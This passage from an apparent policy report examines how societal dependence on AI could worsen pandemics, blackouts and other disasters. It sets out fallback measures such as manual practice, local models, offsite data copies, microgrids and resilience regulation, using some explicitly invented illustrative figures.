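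Earlier detection would help too. Etien Luc Koua of the World Health Organization's Africa office says that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). If cases double every five days (an invented figure), responders who start five days sooner face half as many. But epidemic intelligence includes much besides AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre finds that AI can combine scattered outbreak reports faster than people can, but still wants people to oversee it (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026).

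AI may also speed the design of drugs, tests and vaccines. Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* discusses designing vaccines before a pandemic starts. This could save many lives, but design is often not the slowest step. Tests for Bundibugyo virus existed when the 2026 outbreak began, but the response was still late, which Nuzzo's *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026) attributes to gaps in the system for using those tests. By September 13, the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and there was no licensed vaccine (CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). In November, six months after the WHO declared an emergency, two experimental vaccines were only about to join a trial (Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*).

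### When the help becomes a weak point

A health service that plans to use a remote AI service to cover for sick staff relies on the supplier for its spare capacity, and other health services may be counting on the same capacity.

Cloud computing is cheap partly because customers' demand peaks at different times, but in a pandemic those peaks coincide. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten health services share one provider, and each needs 10 units of computing normally and 30 in an emergency. If the provider plans for at most two emergencies at once, it needs 8 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 140 units. In a pandemic all ten services need 30 units at the same time, or 300 in total, and the provider can supply less than half of that. It could take chips from less urgent customers, but only if it has the contracts and software to do so quickly.

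The provider's engineers get sick as well, and because colleagues infect one another, a whole small team could be absent at once.

### A hypothetical pandemic

All figures in this scenario are invented. A region's health service must treat 1,000 patients a day. Before AI, 100 clinicians treated 10 each. The service has since cut its staff to 80, who treat 12.5 each with AI. Without AI, they would treat 8 each, because they are out of practice.

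A severe pandemic then keeps 30% of staff at home for eight weeks. The 56 remaining clinicians hand more of their work to the AI and each treat 15 patients a day, for a total of 840. A service that had never adopted AI would have 70 clinicians left, treating 700 patients a day.

For the first two weeks, the AI sends some patients to the wrong place because the disease is new, which wastes a tenth of the work. Later the AI service fails for a week, and output drops to 56 × 8 = 448 patients a day. Officials had also used it to trace infections, so cases grow while it is down, and the staff absences last five days longer.

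| Period | Days | Output | Service-days lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI runs but makes errors | 14 | 76% | 3.4 |
| AI works well | 35 | 84% | 5.6 |
| AI fails | 7 | 45% | 3.9 |
| Extra days of staff absence | 5 | 84% | 0.8 |
| Total with AI | 61 | | 13.7 |
| Service that never adopted AI | 56 | 70% | 16.8 |

All four ways of adding harm operate here, and together they cause a loss of 4.7 service-days compared with AI that worked perfectly throughout. The decline of the human fallback accounts for the most, about 1.8, because the week when the AI failed would have been much milder with 100 clinicians in practice. The errors account for 1.2, the missing AI for 1.0 and the longer pandemic for 0.8.

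The service with AI still does better than the one without it, with a vulnerability multiplier of 13.7 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 0.8. The AI would have to fail for about 15 days before the two services did equally well.

Counting only urgent patients reverses the result. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily patients can't wait, and clinicians always treat them first. The service without AI treats all 500 every day, even with 30% of its staff at home. The service with AI also treats all 500 until the AI fails, then turns away 52 a day, or 364 over the week.

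## Could dependence on AI turn a severe disaster into a global catastrophe?

In 2026, dependence on AI probably couldn't turn a severe disaster into a global catastrophe, because most essential services could still run without AI. The danger would grow if AI took over more of the work of running and repairing them, mainly because losing it could slow recovery. A blackout that crews could end in a few months might last a year if they couldn't work without AI, and a year without power could cause famine.

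### Global and existential catastrophes

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophe as a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Its rough reference point is the death of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people today.

An existential catastrophe would be worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A disaster that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually recover.

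### The argument

The argument that losing AI could turn a severe disaster into a global catastrophe has five premises:

1. A disaster removes AI over a wide area.
2. The loss lasts longer than stocks and fallbacks.
3. Essential services fail together.
4. People can't adapt or get outside help in time.
5. Deaths reach a global scale.

Dependence on AI must also be necessary for the disaster to become a global catastrophe, so a disaster that would have killed 10% of humanity anyway doesn't count. This condition is easy to overlook because most research on such disasters models the loss of electricity, which would stop many services with or without AI.

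### How widely and for how long could AI disappear?

Drones have already disrupted data centers in parts of the Gulf and Russia. Cutting off AI worldwide would be much harder, since more than 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI accelerators. But the United States may have about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so a disaster there could leave the rest of the world with only the remaining quarter.

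The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could survive such events. According to ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, an extreme solar storm is unlikely to destroy infrastructure worldwide by itself, but temporary power cuts could cascade into further harm.

Fallbacks can run out quickly. Kamal Kishore, head of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, says in UN News' *UN leads call to prepare ‘for when digital systems fail’* that most telecom towers have nine hours of backup power. Repairs to damaged data centers and transformers can take many months, so the premise that a loss outlasts the fallbacks is the best supported of the five.

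Whether people starve in a blackout can depend on how long it lasts. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, linked electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers in one model, checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, and then simulated a cyberattack on the US grid. If recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared the food fairly. A year-long recovery from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could cause famine.

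Suppose crews could restore a power grid in four months, but they have come to rely on AI that the disaster destroyed, and they work a third as fast without it. The blackout would then last a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how tripling the repair time could turn a food shortage into a famine.

### Would essential services fail together?

A disaster that removed only AI would not stop most essential services in 2026, because few of them depend on it heavily. One that also cut the electricity would stop many of them together, as it would have before AI existed. Dependence on AI matters most in cases between these two, such as when power returns in weeks but the data centers don't. The premise that losing AI would make essential services fail together is therefore the weakest of the five today.

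It could become stronger. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The argument starts from how dependencies add up. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, then:

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

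A system that needs all 20 of its components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of failing that year. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow from neighbors. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers. Manheim imagines a dairy farmer who loses the farm's supply software, no longer knows what is in stock or what the farm usually orders, and can't feed the cows.

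The formula counts only components the farm can't work without. A farmer who can walk into the barn and estimate how much feed is left doesn't depend much on the software. Manheim thinks that the risk is probably not critical yet, but that dependence is growing and that people can lose the ability to use backups.

Manheim's hypothesis also rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false. New technology must keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes easy to afford. And weaknesses must remain hard to find. AI could undermine the last assumption, since it already finds software flaws very quickly, but searching code won't reveal weaknesses such as hospital staff having forgotten how to use paper forms.

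Computer networks are very reliable, but Manheim argues that they remain exposed to unexpected faults because engineers design them to survive only the faults they expect. Yandex's experience fits this argument, since its drills had prepared it to lose one data center but not two within four days.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from within the global system of trade, technology and politics. They cite earlier researchers who attribute crises partly to tighter connections and less diversity. Dependence on a few AI models tightens connections and reduces diversity. Their framework helps explain how this dependence could make a disaster worse, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

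### The "digital pandemic" report

In May 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, published *When digital systems fail* with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the Paris university Sciences Po. The report warns of a "digital pandemic", a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems. An expert panel helped develop its three scenarios.

| Trigger | Early failures | Later effects |
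| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar storm | Satellite navigation within 2 hours, power grids within 4 to 8 | Months of waiting for new transformers |
| Six-day heatwave | Short power cuts and overheating data centers | Mobile capacity falls to 12% of normal for four hours, and many people miss an emergency alert |
| Several broken undersea cables | Satellites can carry only about 8% of normal traffic | Three weeks of radio and paper documents |

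In the heatwave scenario, each early problem stays below the level that would set off an alarm, so nobody declares an emergency. Then backup power fails at one data center during a 14-minute power cut. Recovery takes 31 hours, during which hospitals can't use the shared system that tracks free beds and directs ambulances. The health authority didn't know it depended on that data center, because nobody had consulted it when the system moved to the cloud.

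ITU says the scenarios "are not exercises in forecasting" and that their data and timelines are illustrative. Kishore makes a stronger claim in UN News, saying that a digital disaster will happen at some point.

According to the report, knock-on effects in real disasters also cause up to 89% of the digital disruptions that follow natural hazards, and the number of people affected can be up to ten times the number exposed to the hazard itself. ITU's source for these upper limits is a study of storms and floods whose title gives a fivefold increase in the risk of service disruption. The figures are good evidence that failures spread after physical damage, but not that losing AI would have the same effect. None of the three scenarios includes a death toll.

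### Could people adapt in time?

ITU's experts expect people to adapt badly. In their solar storm scenario, hospital staff who trained only on electronic records can't find patients' information, and bank branches have no cash to hand out. These expectations are based on judgment rather than measurement, but they are consistent with the evidence on lost skills.

ALLFED's research gives more hopeful estimates of what is physically possible. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole, 2016) finds that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) finds that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term.

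Both findings show only what is possible. People would have to learn unfamiliar methods, move food to where others need it and agree to share it, perhaps without working phones. Some regions might fail, but deaths would reach a global scale only if adaptation failed on several continents and outside help failed too. If AI did far more of the world's work, the premise that enough people would adapt might become the weakest in the argument.

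### How deaths could reach a global scale

Even if everyone in the United States died, that would be about 4% of humanity, well short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. To reach that threshold, a disaster would have to hit several large populations directly or through the food supply.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models how a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would affect yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the model, yields fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35% to 48% once stocks of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel run out. Most African countries lose less, because their farms use less machinery and fertilizer. People could offset part of the loss by eating corn and soybeans that now feed animals.

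Countries that use little AI could still be harmed by losing food imports. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses those later yields and finds that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports of these crops. Many of the deaths might therefore be in poor countries that import food, even if the dependence on AI was mostly in rich ones. A nuclear war that dimmed the sun would probably disrupt trade more, with most countries losing 50% to 100% of these imports.

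Both studies assume that infrastructure fails worldwide, and neither includes AI. *What Happens When the Machines Stop?* (Herwix, Tieman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring a multiplier. The researchers simulated two extreme, prolonged blackouts in societies with different degrees of digitalization, and found that a highly digital society's food system was much less resilient. But they modeled digital systems in general rather than AI specifically. Apparently nobody has published an estimate of how much dependence on AI multiplies global vulnerability.

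Other teams also need to check these results, because David Denkenberger of ALLFED co-wrote most of the studies behind them. ALLFED names AI as a risk factor for a different reason. It says AI could make wars, engineered pandemics and cyberattacks more likely or more severe.

### Could an outage become permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki ask what else would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to become existential. They list three endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Neither a widespread infrastructure failure nor a failure to recover within some fixed period establishes any of these. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why survivors scattered across the world, in very different conditions, could never rebuild, even with different institutions or technologies.

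By this standard, losing AI looks very unlikely to be existential on its own. People built power grids, hospitals and chip factories without modern AI, and much of the knowledge survives in books and in places that rely less on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how failures could compound, with broken communications weakening coordination and economic losses slowing repairs, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

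Humanity could also lose its influence gradually by handing more and more decisions to AI, without any disaster. A long outage might interrupt that process, because people would have to make those decisions themselves again.

### What AI adds to hurricane forecasts

AI already helps with much more common disasters. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading conventional models.

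If officials can rely on a forecast earlier, a city has more time to evacuate hospitals and move people inland. The number of lives saved is harder to measure, because it depends on whether officials act on the forecast and whether people can leave.

If DeepMind's model failed during a storm, forecasters would lose only the extra warning it had added, as long as they had kept their older models running. Dependence would grow if agencies stopped paying for the older models, or if forecasters lost the skill to judge a storm themselves.

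### Weighing frequent benefits against rare losses

One way to compare AI's benefits in common disasters with its harm in a rare one is to calculate the average deaths per year. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI saves 2,000 lives a year in hurricanes, floods and other moderate disasters. Suppose also that each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an extreme disaster that would kill 100 million people without dependence on AI, and that dependence would raise the death toll by 10%.

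extra deaths per year = 0.001 × 100,000,000 × 0.1 = 10,000

AI then causes, on average, five times as many deaths as it prevents. The two numbers are equal at a multiplier of only 1.02. But if the extreme disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, dependence causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and AI prevents more deaths than it causes. Nobody knows such probabilities well enough to rule out either result.

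Experience wouldn't settle the question. If such a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that none happens in a century. People would then have seen 200,000 lives saved and no harm.

The average also leaves out the possibility that AI would keep working in the extreme disaster and save lives there too. On the other hand, a billion deaths in one year could do more lasting damage than the same number spread over centuries, because fewer people would be left to help the survivors. And societies don't always have to choose between AI and older methods, since a hurricane center can use the AI forecast and still maintain its older models.

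### Would the multiplier keep growing?

The multiplier would probably grow as AI does more of the work, but there is a limit on how much deeper dependence can make the loss, because output can't fall below zero. If a disaster would cut a service's output by 20% without dependence on AI, dependence can make the loss at most five times as deep. If the disaster would already cut output by 80%, the limit is 1.25 times. So in the worst disasters, dependence can add only a little to the depth of the loss. Losing the last fifth of output could still be deadly if it was keeping people fed, and there is no similar limit on how long the loss lasts.

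Local models could reduce the harm when electricity has returned but data centers are still down, which is the case where AI matters most. A model running on a clinic's computer could explain a drug dose or a repair procedure, though less reliably than the best models.

People could also limit the harm by adapting, as they did at Maersk in 2017, but they would be less able to do so once those who know the work have retired.

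## What would keep services running when AI is lost?

A service is most likely to survive the loss of AI if enough trained people can do its urgent work by hand, using data they can still reach. In 2026, most organizations can arrange this fairly cheaply because they still have the old methods and many of the people who know them. Protecting data centers and chip supplies costs far more and helps in fewer kinds of disaster.

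### Practice and staffing

Aviation has the most experience with deliberate practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions suit it. Since 2019 US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's experiment had trouble with. It is hard to say how well the 2013 advice has worked, because government auditors found in 2016 that the agency couldn't tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

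The output lost to practice depends on how much output falls without AI. In the invented department of ten veterans, output falls to 60% on the first day without AI and recovers within a month. Suppose one practice day a month would keep their output without AI at 90%.

| | Without practice | With practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost in a 30-day outage | 0.2 × 30 = 6 service-days | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 service-days |
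| Lost to practice each year | 0 | 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 service-days |

Practice saves 4.5 service-days per outage, so it saves more service-days than it loses only if such an outage comes more than once every 3.75 years. Few managers would expect outages that often. But managers can schedule practice for quiet days, while a disaster comes when people need the service most. If the outage comes once in 50 years, practice is worthwhile if a service-day lost in the disaster does about 13 times as much harm as one lost to practice. That seems plausible for an emergency department but unlikely for an advertising agency.

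Some ways of practicing without AI take almost no extra effort. For example, a radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's answer and then compare the two. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the radiologist stays in practice at reading scans unaided.

Practice won't keep a service running if there are too few staff, so an organization also needs a minimum number who can work without AI. The hypothetical hospital would need eight radiologists to read all 300 daily scans without AI, but three could read the urgent scans if there were only 100 of them. California already sets minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, but apparently no regulator sets a minimum number of staff who can work without AI.

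### Paper procedures and long drills

US safety guides for electronic health records recommend that each hospital ward keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, advised them to plan for four weeks or more without vital technology. The longer target is much closer to what hospitals have needed after ransomware attacks.

A one-hour drill mostly tests whether staff can find the forms. A drill that runs for several days also tests the night shift, uses up supplies and lets the backup copy of patients' records go out of date. Hospitals can't stop using their records for days just to practice, but they could run the long drill on one ward at a time and keep the computers available for emergencies. But this wouldn't show the problems that arise when every ward needs the same pharmacist.

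Small water companies and rural clinics may need simpler measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer project to help operators with little money for security, is considering a manual drill called a "Day Without Internet". It expects the best advice may often be to remove a connection rather than add more security software. The project runs until December 10, 2026, and has not yet published its findings.

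### Three months cut off from outside

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets the most ambitious official target. Under it, operators of critical infrastructure should be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months and still deliver critical services. These systems are mainly operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

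An operator first lists its equipment and decides which services people can't do without. It then works out which systems those services need and where to disconnect them from everything else. Staff would probably have to do manually any automated process that relied on those connections, such as a business system sending orders to a plant. The operator also keeps tested backups offline and spare equipment where crews can reach it, in case it has to rebuild a system completely.

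The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security likewise asks operators to prepare for up to three months of isolation and to test their plans. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own guidance, which calls for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Governments designed these programs for cyberattacks in wartime, but they are also a good test of dependence on AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, an operator should plan to lose vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools all at once. A utility that passes can run without AI in distant data centers, though it might still rely on AI installed on its own site. The test also assumes healthy staff and undamaged equipment, so a utility that passed could still fail in a pandemic or a solar storm.

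The American Hospital Association (2026) called the US guidance excellent and timely. The main objection is cost. ComplexDiscovery reports that the industry agrees with the idea but doubts the economics, and cites Richard Forno, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, on how expensive it is to build infrastructure that works properly when disconnected.

There is still little evidence that operators can do this. By May, CISA had begun a few pilot assessments. These rely on regional offices that had lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, though CISA had approval to hire 329 people across the agency. The Australian guidance also says that some operators are likely to struggle at first.

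*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Microsoft-funded workshop report by Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), recommends mutual aid among operators, including lending staff in emergencies. This works well when one town floods, but badly when every town has lost the same AI and nobody has staff to lend.

### Software that steps down

Engineers use the term graceful degradation for a planned step down to a simpler service when something breaks. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans could have four levels:

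| Level | What it needs | What staff get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full service | Cloud model and outside network | Sorted scans with draft reports |
| Local model | The hospital's own server | Sorted scans |
| Fixed rules | Ordinary software | Head injuries and suspected strokes first |
| Manual | People, phones and paper | A senior radiologist sets the order |

Each step loses something, but none requires staff to invent a method during the emergency.

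Nine security agencies from seven countries recommend this approach for industrial systems, though there is no penalty for ignoring their advice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells operators to make sure any process that uses AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It advises them to ask whether a supplier's product can work without constant internet access, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. It also recommends that staff learn to check AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems.

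Falling back to a simpler system is harder when AI acts on its own. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that banks need to keep AI systems not only accurate but also under control when the infrastructure around them breaks. If an AI agent loses its connection halfway through a transfer, it can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again the customer may pay twice. A bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that a repeated instruction has no further effect.

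Software companies have used such methods for years, and they work well in ordinary outages. They take engineering time, and someone has to test each level, because a fallback that nobody has run may fail too. They don't help if the disaster also cuts the building's power or disables the computers that run the simpler levels.

### Switching between providers

A program can also send its requests to another AI provider. *ChatGPT Down?* (Ganglani, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, describes the usual tools. The program retries a failed request after a short random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. If failures continue, a "circuit breaker" stops the program from calling the broken service for a while, and the program sends its requests to a second provider.

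The random delay matters because a flood of returning requests can prolong an outage, as happened at AWS in October 2025 and at Microsoft in November 2026.

For one company, a second contract and regular testing probably cost little compared with a long outage. But if everyone switched at once, the remaining providers could be overloaded. If the developer with 40% of the business market failed, the others would have to handle about 67% more work (40 ÷ 60). Customers could reserve capacity in advance, but someone would have to pay for chips that are mostly idle. Switching also fails if both providers run in the damaged cloud region or if the user has no connection.

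### What a local model can do in 2026

A local model avoids both of those problems. It must be either an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, or a commercial model that the supplier agrees to install on site.

Memory sets the main limit:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and people often store them in 4 bits each to save space. A model with 20 billion parameters then needs about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight accelerators of 80 gigabytes each. A computer running a simple model has to read all the parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one). A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second would produce about ten tokens a second from the smaller model, which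 is roughly a person's reading speed. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they run faster.

| | Laptop | Single server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough price | $2,000 or more | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| Power while working | About 50 watts | About 10 kilowatts |
| Can do | Translate, summarize, explain common procedures, write short programs | Harder programming and analysis, for dozens of people at once |
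| Can't do reliably | Recall rare facts, complete long tasks alone | Match the best commercial models, serve thousands of people |

These are rough judgments, and the abilities improve every few months. A small model can store fewer facts, so a clinic shouldn't rely on it to recall a drug dose. The clinic could instead store a drug handbook on the same laptop and have the model find and quote the right page.

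Neither machine has a record of how many beds are free today or what is in the warehouse. That information has to come from a local database, and the model can't replace the database if it was in the lost data center. A general language model also can't replace software that regulators have approved to read scans, though a hospital may be able to run that software on its own server too.

The main advantage of running AI on a laptop or a single server is that it takes little power. A folding solar panel can keep a laptop going. The server would use 60 liters of diesel a day, at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, and one person could deliver that by car. A 100-megawatt data center would use 10,000 times as much.

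Local models can keep working through blackouts, broken cables and the loss of a provider. A nuclear pulse that damages the machine itself would still stop them, and they can be just as wrong as a cloud model about a new disease. They also haven't been seriously tested as a fallback. An easy test would be to give a hospital ward or a repair crew only a local model for a week and measure their work.

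### Copies of data abroad

Estonia, which runs most public services online, has kept copies of important state databases in a data center in Luxembourg since the late 2010s. Luxembourg treats this "data embassy" much as it would treat an ordinary embassy. If an invader or a disaster destroyed the servers in Estonia, the state would still have its records of who owns which land and who receives a pension. Estonia has not yet needed the copies in an emergency.

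In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let public bodies store data in foreign clouds. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved about 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data abroad in under 45 days.

Storing copies of a bank's data costs much less than keeping servers ready to run the bank from those copies. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing 4 petabytes costs $80,000 a month.

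After Ukraine moved data abroad, missiles could no longer destroy it along with domestic servers, but people needed working network links to reach it (Atlantic Council, 2026). A country can reduce this risk by keeping one copy abroad and another at home, plus a small printed or offline extract of what hospitals and utilities need first.

Of the measures here, keeping copies has the strongest evidence. Most AWS customers hit by the Gulf strikes resumed service in other regions, and Yandex Cloud customers with automatic backups lost no data. But copies don't help users who lack power or a connection, and a copy that is always connected to the original can be infected by the same ransomware.

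### Sites that can lose two of their number

Copies need computers to run on. If a company has n equal sites and wants to keep running after losing any k of them, the total equipment it needs, compared with the work it does, is:

equipment ÷ work = n ÷ (n − k)

To survive the loss of any two sites, a service spread equally over six sites needs 1.5 times the equipment required for its normal load. With twelve sites of half the size, it needs only 1.2 times. The data must be copied to at least three different sites so that one copy remains if any two are lost.

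Many smaller data centers would make resilience cheaper, but the industry is building larger ones, partly because training a big model works best with the chips close together. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, considers the danger of basing much of an economy on a few dozen giant campuses. Inference, which means running a trained model, is easier to spread out, so a company could train its models in one place and run them in many.

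The largest cloud companies can already shift work between continents. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this advantage disappears where governments have tied classified military systems closely to a commercial cloud. Those governments may not allow the work to leave the country.

### Air defense, burial and separation

Defending a data center is hard because it is large and can't move. Interceptor missiles can cost millions of dollars each, many times the price of the drones they shoot down, and an army short of them would probably protect its bases and cities first. Strikes may also hurt the owners' business. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that war insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive, and cloud companies there can't credibly promise that strikes won't happen again.

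A few companies run data centers in old bunkers and mines, including one under solid rock in Stockholm. Rock protects the servers from drones, but an AI data center gives off enormous heat, and its cooling equipment and generators usually stay above ground. Satellites can find them there, and losing them can stop the site. Burial probably makes sense for backup copies and small government systems, but much less sense for a giant AI campus.

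Keeping civilian data centers physically apart from military ones might make the civilian sites less attractive as targets. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether the laws of war require states to do this, which remains an open question. Separate buildings would cost more, and an enemy might still attack the civilian ones to hurt the economy.

### Power and transformers

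A microgrid is a small grid that can disconnect from the main one and run on its own supply. In October 2019, when a California utility cut power to prevent wildfires, a microgrid at Blue Lake Rancheria kept the tribe's buildings running, and the tribe took in people who needed electric medical equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, recommends powering data centers with solar microgrids until the main grid can connect them.

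Solar panels and batteries can protect the few machines a hospital can't do without far more easily than they can protect the data center that serves everyone. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated power on average, a 100-megawatt data center needs 400 megawatts of panels, which cover about 10 square kilometers. If the panels power it for eight hours a day, it also needs at least 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries for the other sixteen. On the same assumptions, a hospital's 10-kilowatt AI server needs 40 kilowatts of panels and 160 kilowatt-hours of batteries, which could fit on the roof and in a storeroom.

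Spare transformers are among the best-tested measures for protecting the grid itself. In 2012 a US team trucked three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week. But each large transformer costs millions of dollars, and many designs fit only one site. Since 2006, many US utilities have agreed to sell each other their spares, but the agreement takes effect only if the president declares an emergency after a terrorist attack, so it wouldn't cover a solar storm.

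In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the US bulk power system. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University argues that the grid expansion under way for AI is a "once-in-a-generation" chance to build in security (Regan 2026, *Powering the Future*). It is also a chance to add shielding against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, because metal enclosures, filters and surge protectors are much cheaper to install during construction than afterward. Laboratory tests support these protections, but nobody can test them across a whole region.

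### Chip factories and stockpiles

New factories outside Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war there, but they are slow and very expensive to build. TSMC's planned investment in the United States comes to about $22 billion per factory. Money and targets may not be enough. The EU aims to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that it was on course for 11.7%.

Stockpiling chips is faster but wasteful. Suppose a government bought 10,000 accelerators for hospitals and power grids at $30,000 each, or $300 million. If they lost 30% of their value a year, the rate used in Epoch AI's economic model, the first year in storage would cost $90 million. It would be better to let a company use the chips every day under a contract that gives hospitals priority in an emergency. Since accelerators that are already running should last for years, deciding in advance who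 gets them may do more good than buying extra ones.

### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest in making resilience compulsory. Its Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave member states until July 17, 2026, to identify organizations that provide essential services in 11 sectors, including energy, health and water. After a state notifies them, these organizations have nine months to assess their risks and ten to put resilience measures in place, so many plans aren't due until 2027. The directive covers natural disasters, sabotage and pandemics. It leaves data centers mostly to NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that requires backups and crisis plans.

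Financial firms have followed stricter rules since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave any that support a critical function. European regulators also supervise the most important suppliers directly and can fine them up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day they fail to comply, for up to six months. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the three largest cloud providers but no company whose main business is AI models. Banks probably also plan their exits on the assumption that other banks won't be leaving the same supplier at the same time.

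British financial regulators take a more direct approach by requiring each firm to set the longest disruption it would tolerate to an important service, then show it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. These tests could easily include the loss of AI, and a similar rule could work for hospitals. Britain also lets regulators supervise critical suppliers to the financial sector. It has treated data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024 and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, is considering new cybersecurity rules for them.

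In the United States, bank regulators can examine some technology suppliers, but data centers have no critical infrastructure status of their own. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for analyzing their new risks or coordinating with the industry. In ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading on cybersecurity. That could be awkward because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, as SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes.

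Designation could bring data centers federal help and attention. But it would do little for a hospital that can't work without them, because it protects the supply of AI and not backup methods for working without it.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It calls for making operational resilience a central aim of US AI security policy and for using more AI in the cyber defenses of industrial systems. AI defenses may be sensible against attackers who use AI, but they add another dependence, and operators would need a way to defend themselves when those defenses fail.

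### The Carnegie agenda

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) sets out an agenda for AI in US critical infrastructure, applying lessons from earlier technologies. The Carnegie Endowment published it on December 3, 2026, after a year of research. Its recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and nongovernmental groups.

Pendleton and colleagues argue mainly that safeguards should be in place before AI becomes so embedded that fixing problems is prohibitively expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They think the large sums now being invested in AI can cover the extra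 cost of safeguards.

They may overstate how much we already depend on AI. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but people still restart grids with telephones and conventional software. If dependence is weaker than they think, their argument for acting early is stronger, because more of the old fallbacks can still be saved.

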